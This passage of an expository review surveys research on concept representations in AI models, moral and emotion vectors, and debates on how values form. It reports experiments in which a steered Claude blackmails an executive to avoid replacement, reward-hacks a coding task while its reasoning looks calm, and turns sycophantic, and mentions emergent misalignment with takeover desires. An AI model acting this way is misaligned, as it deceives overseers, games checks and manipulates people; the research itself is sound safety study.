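exp(−|log *D*₁ − log *D*₂| / *t*)

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are its lengths in the two networks, adjusted for overall scale, and a smaller *t* makes the test stricter. If a link is twice as long in one network as in the other, its weight is 0.5 when *t* is 1 and practically zero when *t* is 0.01. As You and colleagues made the test stricter, agreement fell and the advantage of more capable models faded, for neighbours and for trees alike. So two models might agree that a white lie is closer to tact than to fraud, while one places it right beside tact and the other almost halfway to fraud.

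The similarities among concepts within each model can be enough to translate between models. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures with words without any paired examples. They looked for the assignment that best aligned the similarities among the pictures with those among the words. With ten categories there are about 3.6 million possible assignments, so a computer can check them all, and the best results were completely correct. A method meant for larger problems classified 51.1% of pictures correctly on a standard ten-category test, where guessing would give 10%. These results are encouraging for translating an AI's concepts into ours, though ten categories of familiar things are an easy case.

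### Similar representations, different reasoning

Two models might represent a problem in the same way and then do different things with it. Usama and Chang (2026) looked for this in *Convergence Without Understanding* by giving 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and avoiding popular misconceptions. For each model, they found the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

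They interpret this as agreement about the input and disagreement about the reasoning. The drop is large, but it may have another cause. Late layers have to prepare the next word in a format specific to each model, and differences in format would lower the score even if the reasoning were the same.

More surprisingly, untrained models with random weights agreed with one another more than trained models did, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. These scores aren't corrected for chance, and the width effect could explain a lot of them. With 800 problems and 4,000 dimensions, a typical width for medium-sized language models, the formula for pure noise gives 0.83. But the untrained models also shared more neighbours, 0.592 against 0.435, on a measure where chance would give less than 0.01. Their agreement is therefore real, and it can't come from training. Networks with similar designs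 process the same text in similar ways from the start.

This exposes a limit of the shuffling correction, which tests only whether two representations are related. It doesn't show whether the relation comes from learning about the world or from having similar machinery and the same input. Finding out also requires a comparison with untrained networks. The result doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, which mainly concerns what happens as trained models improve, but it means a high score alone is poor evidence of shared understanding.

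Usama and Chang also found that models' representations were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation. In the other subjects, models may reach the right answer in different ways, and models with similar representations may be making the same mistake.

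### Which is the odd one out?

Models could all agree with each other and still not represent things as humans do. To compare models with people, researchers mostly use a task in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object provides a context for comparing the others. Tomatoes and milk go together as food when the third object is a table, but if it is wine, the milk may go with the wine because both are drinks.

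THINGS, the main collection of these judgments, covers 1,854 everyday objects. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that it contains 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people. That is less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible sets of three, but the judgments follow regular patterns, which researchers have summarised by scoring each object on 66 dimensions chosen to predict people's choices. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* notes that some dimensions are perceptual, such as "red" or "round", and others conceptual, such as "animal-related".

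In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) had AI models play the same game. They collected 4.7 million judgments from the models and also summarised them in 66 dimensions. People could interpret these dimensions, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgments. The models included ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also process images. Xinhua (2025) reported that models that could also process images made choices more consistent with people's. Du and colleagues describe the two sets of representations as fundamentally similar but not identical. Using the same number of dimensions for both makes them easier to compare, but it isn't evidence that a model and a person have the same number of concepts.

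Researchers can also test a model's internal representations without asking it to play the odd-one-out game. They compute the dot product between the points for each pair of the three objects. The pair with the largest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining object is the model's odd one out. Guessing would match one human choice in three. Because people disagree with one another, researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy that this disagreement allows, which is about 68% for THINGS.

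In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on LLaMA3-70B, an open language model trained only on text. They used a reverse dictionary task. After a few worked examples, the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to supply the word "moon". The researchers recorded the model's representation of each concept just before it answered. These representations matched 52.4% of human choices, against 43.5% for an older method that gives each word a single fixed representation. The model's score was a little over halfway from guessing to the noise ceiling, which is impressive given that people saw pictures and the model had only descriptions.

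The same representations did better on tasks that depend less on a quick visual impression. They sorted objects into human categories such as food and animals with 90.6% accuracy. Xu and colleagues also used them to place objects on scales, such as the speed or size of animals. These placements correlated strongly with human ratings on 48 of 52 scales, with a median correlation of 0.82. The model did worst at rating clothing by age.

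### Colour, touch and other gaps

LLaMA3-70B did worst on odd-one-out choices that people had made by colour or texture. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the human dimensions from the model's representations, the biggest gaps were in colour, followed by texture and shape. They compared this with people blind from birth, who learn about colours mainly by inference and whose knowledge of them differs from that of sighted people.

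*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, by Xu, Peng and colleagues, compared about 4,442 word concepts in people and language models. The title states the main finding. "Grounding" here means experience through the senses, and sensorimotor features are those tied to the senses and to bodily movement.

Text contains a surprising amount of information about perception. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* compares recovering this information to landing on a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only an archive of text, and trying to work out how they perceived things. It reports that language models predict some human sensory judgments. Huh and colleagues likewise found that models trained on text place colours in roughly the arrangement that people perceive.

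These results are compatible. A model can learn from text that orange lies between red and yellow without learning how much colour matters when a person glances at a tomato, a fire engine and a cucumber, because text rarely mentions what everybody can see. The gap should be narrower for the many models that now also train on images, and Du and colleagues' comparison suggests that it is. Images are less able to convey the experience of effort, pain or hunger. If some human values depend on such experience, a close match on household objects is weak evidence that a model's concepts will also match ours on those values.

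All of these measurements come from models older or smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Comparing representations requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best systems.

### Models and brains

Researchers can use brain data to compare people and models without relying on what people choose. In most studies, they give a person and a model the same text or pictures and record the person's brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's activations. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is called the brain score.

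LLaMA3-70B's representations of objects predicted activity across much of the visual system when people looked at pictures of those objects, although the model had never processed a picture. They predicted activity best in regions that respond to categories such as faces, places and bodies. In early visual areas, dimensions derived from human judgments explained more of the activity than the model's representations did. This fits the model's difficulty with colour and texture.

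Larger models often have higher brain scores, but size may also inflate these scores, because a formula with more dimensions can fit more patterns. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that they broadly support the Platonic hypothesis. One of the studies, by Lin and colleagues, controlled for width by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. This shrank the advantage of larger models and sometimes reversed it. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, an amount closer to what a child hears, had nearly the highest brain scores. Training on billions of words improved their predictions of text but not their match with the brain.

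In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. Their data came from six people watching a television series. Because each moment of a recording resembles the next, shuffling the moments would have made the chance level look too low. The researchers instead slid one recording along against the other, which keeps the order of events but breaks the match. EEG models that better captured general features of brain activity were more like other EEG models, both on CKA and on shared neighbours. They were also more like language models on CKA, but not consistently on shared neighbours, which is the reverse of what the Aristotelian hypothesis would suggest. Data from six viewers and one series can't overturn that hypothesis, but the result gives some reason to doubt that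 shared neighbours are what converges in every kind of data.

### What a matching geometry leaves open

Even strong agreement wouldn't show that models have found the structure of reality. Ramidi and Scharp point out that all the data come from human conditions on Earth. People decide what to photograph and write the captions, so pictures and text could agree because both reflect human interests. This matters little for whether today's models have human-like concepts, but it means that agreement between models trained on human data can't show whether later systems would keep those concepts if they learned mainly from their own experiments.

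Similar geometry doesn't determine what a representation means either. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system detects a dog, but also when it detects a horse in bad light. If the state means "dog", the system is wrong about the horse, but if it means "dog or badly lit horse", the system is right. Two networks that both have this state could get a perfect similarity score whichever meaning is correct.

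Landau and Keren favour theories on which a state's meaning depends partly on its function and how the rest of the system uses it. If a state makes a robot fetch a lead, and the robot fails whenever the animal is a horse, that is a reason to interpret the state as meaning "dog". On this view, researchers have to trace how later parts of a network use a representation, which a similarity matrix doesn't show.

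CKA and shared neighbours also don't measure a model's motives. Like probes, they can't distinguish a model that avoids deception from one that uses it if both represent their possible actions in the same way.

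## Moral and emotional concepts inside language models

Most of the comparisons described so far between models and people used household objects. In 2026, researchers looked for moral concepts in small and medium-sized open models, and for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model when the work began. In every case they found directions that correspond to human categories. But they started from lists of human categories, so it isn't clear how much of the match comes from the models rather than the lists.

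### Five kinds of moral concern

Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped to develop, holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty. Hurting a child violates care, cheating at cards violates fairness, and desecrating a grave violates sanctity. The theory also predicts that these concerns form two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities. A rival theory says that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm. A model that had learned morality in that form would need only one moral direction.

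In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven open models, each in a pre-trained and a post-trained version. They began with one-sentence scenarios that psychologists use to illustrate the five moral foundations, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more in the same style, and experts reviewed them. The final set had about 200 scenarios per foundation, plus about 200 in which somebody merely breaks a social convention. To get the concept vector *v* for care, the researchers took the model's average activity at the end of the care scenarios, subtracted its average at the end of the convention scenarios, and scaled the result to a length of 1. Both sets describe behaviour that others might disapprove of, so the subtraction should remove general disapproval and leave what is specific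 to care.

The researchers then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Each post's score, *v* · *h*, is high when the model's activity, *h*, points along the vector, *v*. Posts about care should score higher on the care vector than posts with no moral content.

Posts about each moral foundation scored higher on that foundation's vector than non-moral posts did in all seven pre-trained models, but the differences were modest. If one post about a given foundation and one non-moral post were drawn at random, a useless vector would give the moral post the higher score 50% of the time, and a perfect one 100%. The median across the pre-trained models was about 61% for authority, the easiest foundation to separate, and 56% for loyalty, the hardest. These figures come from the layer that worked best for each vector on the same posts, so they would probably be lower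 on new ones. In the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, moral posts scored below non-moral ones in a third of the layers. Post-training reduced this to 4%.

The pre-trained models already separated the moral foundations, so this structure must come largely from human text. Post-training then made care much easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B but made all five foundations harder to separate in the smallest Qwen model.

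Yu and colleagues also steered the models as the models rated statements in a moral questionnaire. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the ratings rose or fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. They tried every layer and kept the best one that met their standard, so the result means that nearly every model has at least one layer where the vector works. In the 11 models they checked, scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points, so the steering didn't simply damage the models. But rating statements is a very limited kind of behaviour, and the same steering might have little effect when a model handles a real request.

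### Directions that partly overlap

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how the moral foundations relate to one another inside a model, mainly using OLMo-2 1B, an open model with only 1.5 billion weights. For each of six foundations, including liberty, the study used 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. A probe learned from 32 of these pairs to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones.

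A probe's weights *w* also form a direction. The cosine of the angle between two such directions is

cos(*i*, *j*) = *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ / (|*w*ᵢ| |*w*ⱼ|)

The cosines between the six directions averaged 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. They would be close to 1 if the model had a single detector for anything moral, and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common. Individual pairs at a typical middle layer ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. Roughly, a part common to all six directions makes up about 26% of each one's squared length, and the other 74% is specific to that direction.

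To test whether the common part was a side effect of the method, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes in the same way on non-moral concepts, including verb tense, grammaticality and positive or negative sentiment. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.013. When the non-moral probes all used one shared set of neutral sentences instead of matched pairs, the average rose to 0.53, twice the average for the moral probes.

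The moral probes used matched pairs, so they avoid that problem. But the contrast between 0.26 and 0.013 is less impressive than it looks, because tense and sentiment have no particular reason to be related, whereas the six foundations all concern right and wrong. Six emotions or six kinds of food would have been a fairer comparison. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the common part might reflect emotion more than morality.

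The similarity between the foundations does at least come from training. This needed checking because Usama and Chang found that untrained networks can resemble each other surprisingly closely. At the start of OLMo-2's training, the average cosine was 0.06 and the probes did no better than guessing. After 5,000 steps, the cosine was 0.34 and the probes were 97% accurate. Over the next 31,000 steps, the cosine fell to 0.29 as the foundations slowly became more distinct.

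### A test that could not succeed

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should lie closer to each other than to loyalty, authority and sanctity. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson took the average cosine between foundations in the same group and subtracted the average cosine between foundations in different groups. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the calculation for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. The *p*-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the predicted division does.

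There are very few divisions to compare:

½ × 6! / (3! × 3!) = 10

Even if the predicted division ranked first, *p* would be 1/10. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05, so no result from any model could have passed. A theory with eight foundations in two groups of four would have allowed 35 divisions and a minimum *p* of about 0.03.

The actual results weren't close either. In OLMo-2 1B, the predicted division didn't rank above fourth out of ten at any layer. This is some reason to doubt that the two groups exist in the model, but there could still be a weak effect.

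Yu and colleagues didn't find the two groups either. In 12 of their 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory groups fairness with care. This doesn't mean the models are unlike people, because cross-cultural studies that the researchers discuss suggest that the two groups don't appear consistently among people, and may partly reflect the Western samples in which psychologists first found them.

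### When two foundations conflict

Reblitz-Richardson also used 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. For each pair of foundations, a new probe learned to tell the dilemmas from neutral text. The question was how much of this probe's direction lies in the plane formed by the directions of the two foundations in conflict. The measure is

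*S* = |projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane|²

which is 1 if the direction lies entirely in the plane and 0 if it is at right angles to it. The average was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes formed by two foundations that weren't in the dilemma. The direction for care-against-authority dilemmas therefore has something to do with care and authority, in roughly equal parts, but about 88% of it is something else.

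Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment", but the evidence for this is thin. The dilemmas were very short stories and the other moral sentences were plain statements, so much of the remaining 88% may be a difference in style, as Reblitz-Richardson's own analysis indicates. The probes also never had to predict a verdict, and equal shares of care and authority may show only that both appear in the story.

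### Whether the two moral studies conflict

Yu and colleagues emphasise that the foundations are separate, which they take as support for theories with several kinds of moral concern. Reblitz-Richardson emphasises that the directions share a common part. These findings are compatible, partly because the studies subtracted different things. Yu and colleagues subtracted breaches of convention, which would remove a general sense that somebody is misbehaving. Reblitz-Richardson subtracted neutral sentences, which contain no misbehaviour, so that sense would remain and could make up some of the common part.

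They also measured different things. Yu and colleagues compared posts' scores along a vector, while Reblitz-Richardson compared the angles between directions. A direction can share a quarter of its squared length with others and still distinguish posts about care from posts with no moral content.

The results also agree in some details. Loyalty and authority are the closest pair in the middle layer of Reblitz-Richardson's model, and they lie very close together in every model that Yu and colleagues tested. The results differ on sanctity, which stands apart from the other foundations in 12 of those 14 models but groups with care at 10 of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B. The studies used different models and different sentences, and either difference could explain this.

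### Distinctions that models blur

Language models may distinguish loyalty from authority less than people do. People usually notice when the two conflict, as when a soldier disobeys an officer to protect the rest of the unit. Yu and colleagues measured the distance between the two concepts in 14 models, using a scale where 1 means that two sets of scores differ by about one standard deviation. The distance was between 0.06 and 0.27 in every model. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority. The researchers suspect that training which rewards compliance pushes loyalty and authority together. However, pre-trained models show the same closeness, so post-training can't be the whole explanation.

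Some models also mix up moral and non-moral kinds of "good". In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya compared how models represent the moral goodness of a sentence's content and the correctness of its grammar. In some models, moral value influenced the representation of grammar more than it influences people's judgments of grammar. Such a model might treat a grammatical sentence about a cruel act as slightly ungrammatical.

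Cho and colleagues then removed the moral direction from the models' activity. With a direction *v* of length 1, the usual way to do this is to replace *h* with

*h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*

which leaves everything else in *h* unchanged. This repaired the judgments of grammar, which is good evidence that the moral direction was causing the distortion. The mistake itself is harmless, but the same kind of confusion would matter more if a model treated a well-written plan as a more ethical one.

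A model's moral verdicts can also change when its concepts should give the same answer. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) cites studies in which models judged the same case differently when the wording or the supposed source changed. According to the paper, these results don't show the cause. The new wording might change how the model represents the case, or it might only affect the choice of answer at the last step.

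### 171 emotions in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied a much more capable model in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, and went further in testing what its concepts do. They listed 171 emotion words, from "blissful" to "vindictive", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each, about a character who feels that emotion. The stories could not use the word or a direct synonym, so they had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and thought.

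The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity from the fiftieth word fragment onward, to give the emotion time to become clear. To get the vector for desperation, they subtracted the average for all the emotions from the average for the desperation stories. They also removed the main directions along which activity varied in emotionally neutral dialogues, because these directions had sometimes affected the readings.

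The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user said that some Tylenol, a painkiller, had taken all the pain away, and asked for help getting more. When only the dose in the message changed, from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active just before Claude's reply.

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, or how pleasant they are, and arousal, or how intense they are. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions along which their 171 vectors differed most. The first direction accounted for 26% of the variation and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in an earlier study, positions along the first direction correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and positions along the second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. The researchers don't consider this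 surprising, because a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same pattern. The match is mainly a check that the vectors roughly represent the emotions they are labelled with.

### Stated preferences

To test whether the vectors affect what Claude prefers, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked it to choose between each pair, in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

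Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities by an average of 212 points and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if an activity starts level with another and gains 212 points, it wins with probability

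1 / (1 + 10^(−212/400)) ≈ 0.77

An activity that loses 303 points would win only about 15% of the time.

The effect is large, but it is less clear what it means. The push acted on the words describing the activity, so it may have changed what the activity seemed to involve. A person who gives "organise a party" a hostile reading might imagine a different kind of party. The choices were also hypothetical, since Claude never had to carry out the activities.

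### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The experiments on misconduct come closer to real behaviour. In one scenario, Claude plays Alex, a company's AI email assistant. It learns from the company's emails that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version often recognised the scenario as a test and so rarely attempted blackmail.

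To study cheating, the researchers asked the model to write a program that adds up 100,000 numbers within a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than the standard method. The numbers in each test list happened to be evenly spaced, so a program could pass with a shortcut that gives wrong answers for other lists. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking.

The table gives the share of runs with misconduct. Each push was 5% of the typical size of the model's activity.

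| | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Reward hacking | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These results cover one scenario and one programming task. Across seven impossible programming tasks, with pushes of up to 10%, reward hacking rose from about 5% with the strongest push away from "desperate" to about 70% with the strongest push towards it.

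Steering the model towards "happy" or towards "sad" reduced blackmail, so neither negative emotions nor strong steering always makes it behave worse. A little anger increased blackmail, but with a lot of anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Making the model less nervous also led to more blackmail, with fewer moral doubts in its reasoning. These patterns fit the researchers' explanation that the model learned from human writing how people act under various emotions and uses this when it plays the Assistant.

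In the programming task, the model's written reasoning read as calm and methodical while it cheated under the push towards "desperate", so somebody who monitored only that reasoning could have missed the cause. The push away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, suggests that developers could watch the vectors for early warning of misconduct.

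Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering it away from them made it harsher. In one test, a user was frightened because their paintings seemed to predict disasters. Claude normally answers politely that coincidence is the likely explanation, but when steered towards "loving", it told the user not to fear their "gift".

### No lasting mood and no claim of feeling

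Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign in Claude of a lasting emotional state, such as the sadness that usually stays with a person for a while after bad news, even when they read something funny. The emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, and they work the same way for the user, the Assistant and characters in a story. If Claude writes a sad scene and then answers a cheerful question, the "sad" vector can be active in the scene and inactive in the answer.

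The researchers looked for a lasting state by writing dialogues in which a character feels something but hides it or talks about something else, and training a probe to name the emotion. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that these methods can't detect, or the model could recompute the emotion from earlier text when needed.

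Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns they found "functional emotions". They mean that the model behaves as a person with the emotion might, and that its internal emotion concepts help cause this behaviour. They don't claim that Claude feels anything. They note that it has no heartbeat, hormones or facial expressions, and that their experiments don't address whether it has any experiences.

### How the choice of categories affects the findings

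Averaging a model's activations over each of two sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other always produces a direction, whatever the texts contain. Someone with a different list of moral foundations could have built vectors for those instead. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly note that their method for extracting emotion concepts could also extract concepts such as hunger or physical soreness.

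Letting an algorithm group a model's activity without labels is a fairer test of whether the model itself divides morality into foundations. Reblitz-Richardson did this for the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2 as it processed moral sentences. The best match between the groups and the foundations scored 0.032, where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. A probe can find information about the foundations in the model's activity, but that information accounts for little of the activity's overall variation.

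The choice of sentences also matters. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the directions from 30 of the psychologists' original scenarios and compared them with those from the first set of sentences. The two directions for care had a cosine of 0.19, and the two for authority only 0.07. Directions for different foundations built from the same set of sentences were more alike, with an average cosine of about 0.4. Five scenarios per foundation give a noisy estimate, and both sets used one shared group of neutral sentences, which inflates the cosines within a set. Still, a vector labelled "authority" seems to depend heavily on the examples used to build it.

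Language models also wrote most of the examples. GPT-5 mini expanded the scenarios for Yu and colleagues, Claude wrote Reblitz-Richardson's sentences, and the model examined in the emotion study wrote the emotion stories itself. Models may write about morality and emotion in a more stereotyped way than people do. Reblitz-Richardson's probes were nearly perfect on machine-written pairs, whereas the vectors that Yu and colleagues tested on real Reddit posts separated those posts only modestly. The studies differ in other ways, but we would expect this gap if tidy examples make concepts look clearer than they are.

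Naming the features also requires interpretation. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the moral foundations into finer features, and some of the results are convincing. In one model, for example, care split into physical suffering and emotional distress. They told GPT-5.1 to name the features without forcing moral labels on them, and had people check the answers. Even so, their list for "authority" includes a feature that responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and the one for "fairness" includes a feature about the quality of evidence in medical studies.

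These features were the ten at each layer closest to each foundation's vector. The autoencoder for that model has about 131,000 features per layer, so the researchers looked at fewer than one in 2,000. It is reasonable to start from the concepts one cares about, but the features that people can recognise may not be typical of the rest. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that behaviour such as blackmail involves many interacting representations, some human-like and some not. A search that starts from 171 human emotions is unlikely to find the representations that aren't human-like.

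## How a concept a model knows comes to guide its behaviour

A language model can have a concept vector for care without caring about anyone. Writers on AI safety express this objection as "the genie knows but doesn't care", meaning that a genie may understand exactly what someone meant by a wish and still grant it in a way they would hate. Steering experiments don't fully answer the objection, because a value has to guide the model even when no experimenter is changing its activations.

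But the objection doesn't establish how often systems that learn from human text and then go through post-training know what people value without caring about it, and people who accept the objection disagree sharply about that.

### Monkeys at typewriters

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that training an AI on human data makes human concepts more prominent in its thinking, but they say that "this doesn't help much" (*If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*). Similarly, a million monkeys at typewriters won't produce the collected works of Shakespeare. Settling for the first act of *Hamlet* and changing every typo to the closest real word would make success astronomically more likely, but the monkeys would still fail. To use invented numbers, if the chance rose from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰,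 it would be 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher but would still be negligible.

The arithmetic is right, but it only matters if the chance was already astronomically small. The monkey analogy mostly restates the conclusion, because monkeys type at random, while developers reward some behaviour and penalise the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares's actual argument is about how an AI's drives form. They expect a more advanced AI to pursue whatever results from the balance of its many internal forces. A concept like kindness might be part of that balance. The AI could then have a drive loosely related to kindness, but they think this would not be enough, because "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target".

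This combines two claims, that training will give human concepts only a loose influence on an AI's drives and that a loose influence ends in disaster. The book's case for catastrophe depends on both, but only the first is about how motives form.

As evidence of strange drives, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites AI systems that seem to try to keep psychotic people psychotic. No developer wanted this, but it isn't obviously alien, since people also flatter one another and humour one another's delusions. Steering Claude towards its representation of "loving" had a similar effect, so a very human-like representation can contribute to such failures.

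### What evolution could not aim at

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes but produced people who mostly don't care about doing so. Carlsmith replies in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that people couldn't have cared about inclusive genetic fitness, roughly a creature's success at passing on its genes directly and through relatives, because nobody had the concept until quite recently. Selection could only attach motives to things a brain could already detect, such as sweetness or a baby's cry. These used to go along with fitness fairly well, but less so now that people drink diet cola and use contraception.

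A language model has a concept of honesty before post-training starts. When developers reward honest replies, the model can become motivated by honesty itself rather than by a cruder stand-in for it. Carlsmith thinks this makes human-like motives more likely, though not certain.

It seems to matter when a model learns a concept. People who learn about genetic fitness in a biology class don't usually start wanting to maximise it, because their motives formed long before. If an AI learned what honesty was only after its goals had formed, the concept might have just as little effect on its behaviour.

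But pre-training also gives a model concepts that would make bad goals. A model that has read enough human writing has the concepts of "what the examiner wants to hear" and "what I can get away with". A reward for replies that look honest fits those concepts at least as well as it fits honesty. Carlsmith's argument is therefore a reason to think human-like motives are more likely, but it doesn't show that they would be the motives we want.

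Carlsmith also notes that fairly basic training has produced behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He complains that pessimists tend to treat incidents like Sydney, the erratic character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the scarcity of such incidents as evidence that it is easy. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, it has mostly been for reasons a person can understand, such as finishing the task or staying harmless. In his view, nobody has yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a truly strange goal.

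Still, Carlsmith ends up closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on this point than his reply suggests. He finds some of the written reasoning that models produced in tests for scheming rather creepy. He thinks it quite plausible that, if we really understood how these systems make decisions, their motives would turn out to be strange and lead to alien behaviour on many realistic inputs. He is more optimistic than they are mostly because he doubts that safety requires human-like motives.

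### Post-training as evidence about a character

None of this explains how a motive would form around a concept. Marks and colleagues offer an explanation they call the persona selection model, in which a language model is something like an author who learned a huge number of characters, or personas, during pre-training. They stress that the idea isn't new and that they aimed to name it and collect the evidence.

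The opening of a dialogue between a user and an AI assistant doesn't establish the assistant's character. The assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative, and a pre-trained network's predictions of how the dialogue continues reflect a probability for each possibility.

Post-training changes those probabilities. Each example consists of an input *x* and a reply *y* that the developers reinforce. On this model, the example works as evidence. Characters who would have been likely to give that reply become more probable, and the others become less so:

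P(character | *x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*, character) × P(character) / P(*y* | *x*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The denominator is the probability of the reply averaged over all the characters, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation can narrow that range further. Someone can get a model to answer a harmful request by first showing it a long series of dialogues in which the assistant agreed to such requests. According to Marks and colleagues, those dialogues are overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything.

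If this account is right, knowing and caring are more closely linked than the genie example suggests. A network that plays a character has to predict what the character would do, so information about the character's values shapes what the network does. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many sentences stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but never on German replies. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it acted on that description and answered in German.

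Replying in German is an easy case because no other goal conflicts with it. A value has to keep guiding the system's behaviour even when acting on it means giving up something, such as a higher score or the completion of its task.

### What insecure code teaches

The best-known evidence for the persona selection model is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples mentioned neither.

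Suppose that before this training the Assistant is almost certainly a helpful expert, but might be a careless beginner or a saboteur. The beginner sometimes writes insecure code by mistake, and the saboteur often does so on purpose. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Character | Probability at the start | Chance of insecure code, unasked | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
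| Helpful expert | 95% | 1% | 42% | 2% |
| Careless beginner | 4% | 20% | 36% | 38% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 50% | 22% | 60% |

The middle result comes from multiplying each starting probability by the chance of insecure code. This gives 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 for the expert, 0.008 for the beginner and 0.005 for the saboteur. Dividing each by their total, 0.0225, gives 42%, 36% and 22%. After ten insecure examples, the saboteur's probability would be above 99.9%, because even a careless beginner usually writes secure code. A real model changes far more slowly, because each training step adjusts the weights only slightly, but these adjustments can add up over thousands of examples.

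The developers in this example rewarded one narrow habit, and the model came to act like the kind of person who would have it. Saboteurs in human writing tend to have other bad habits too, so the model became more likely to show those. Teaching a model to give wrong answers to medical questions can also make it behave badly in other areas.

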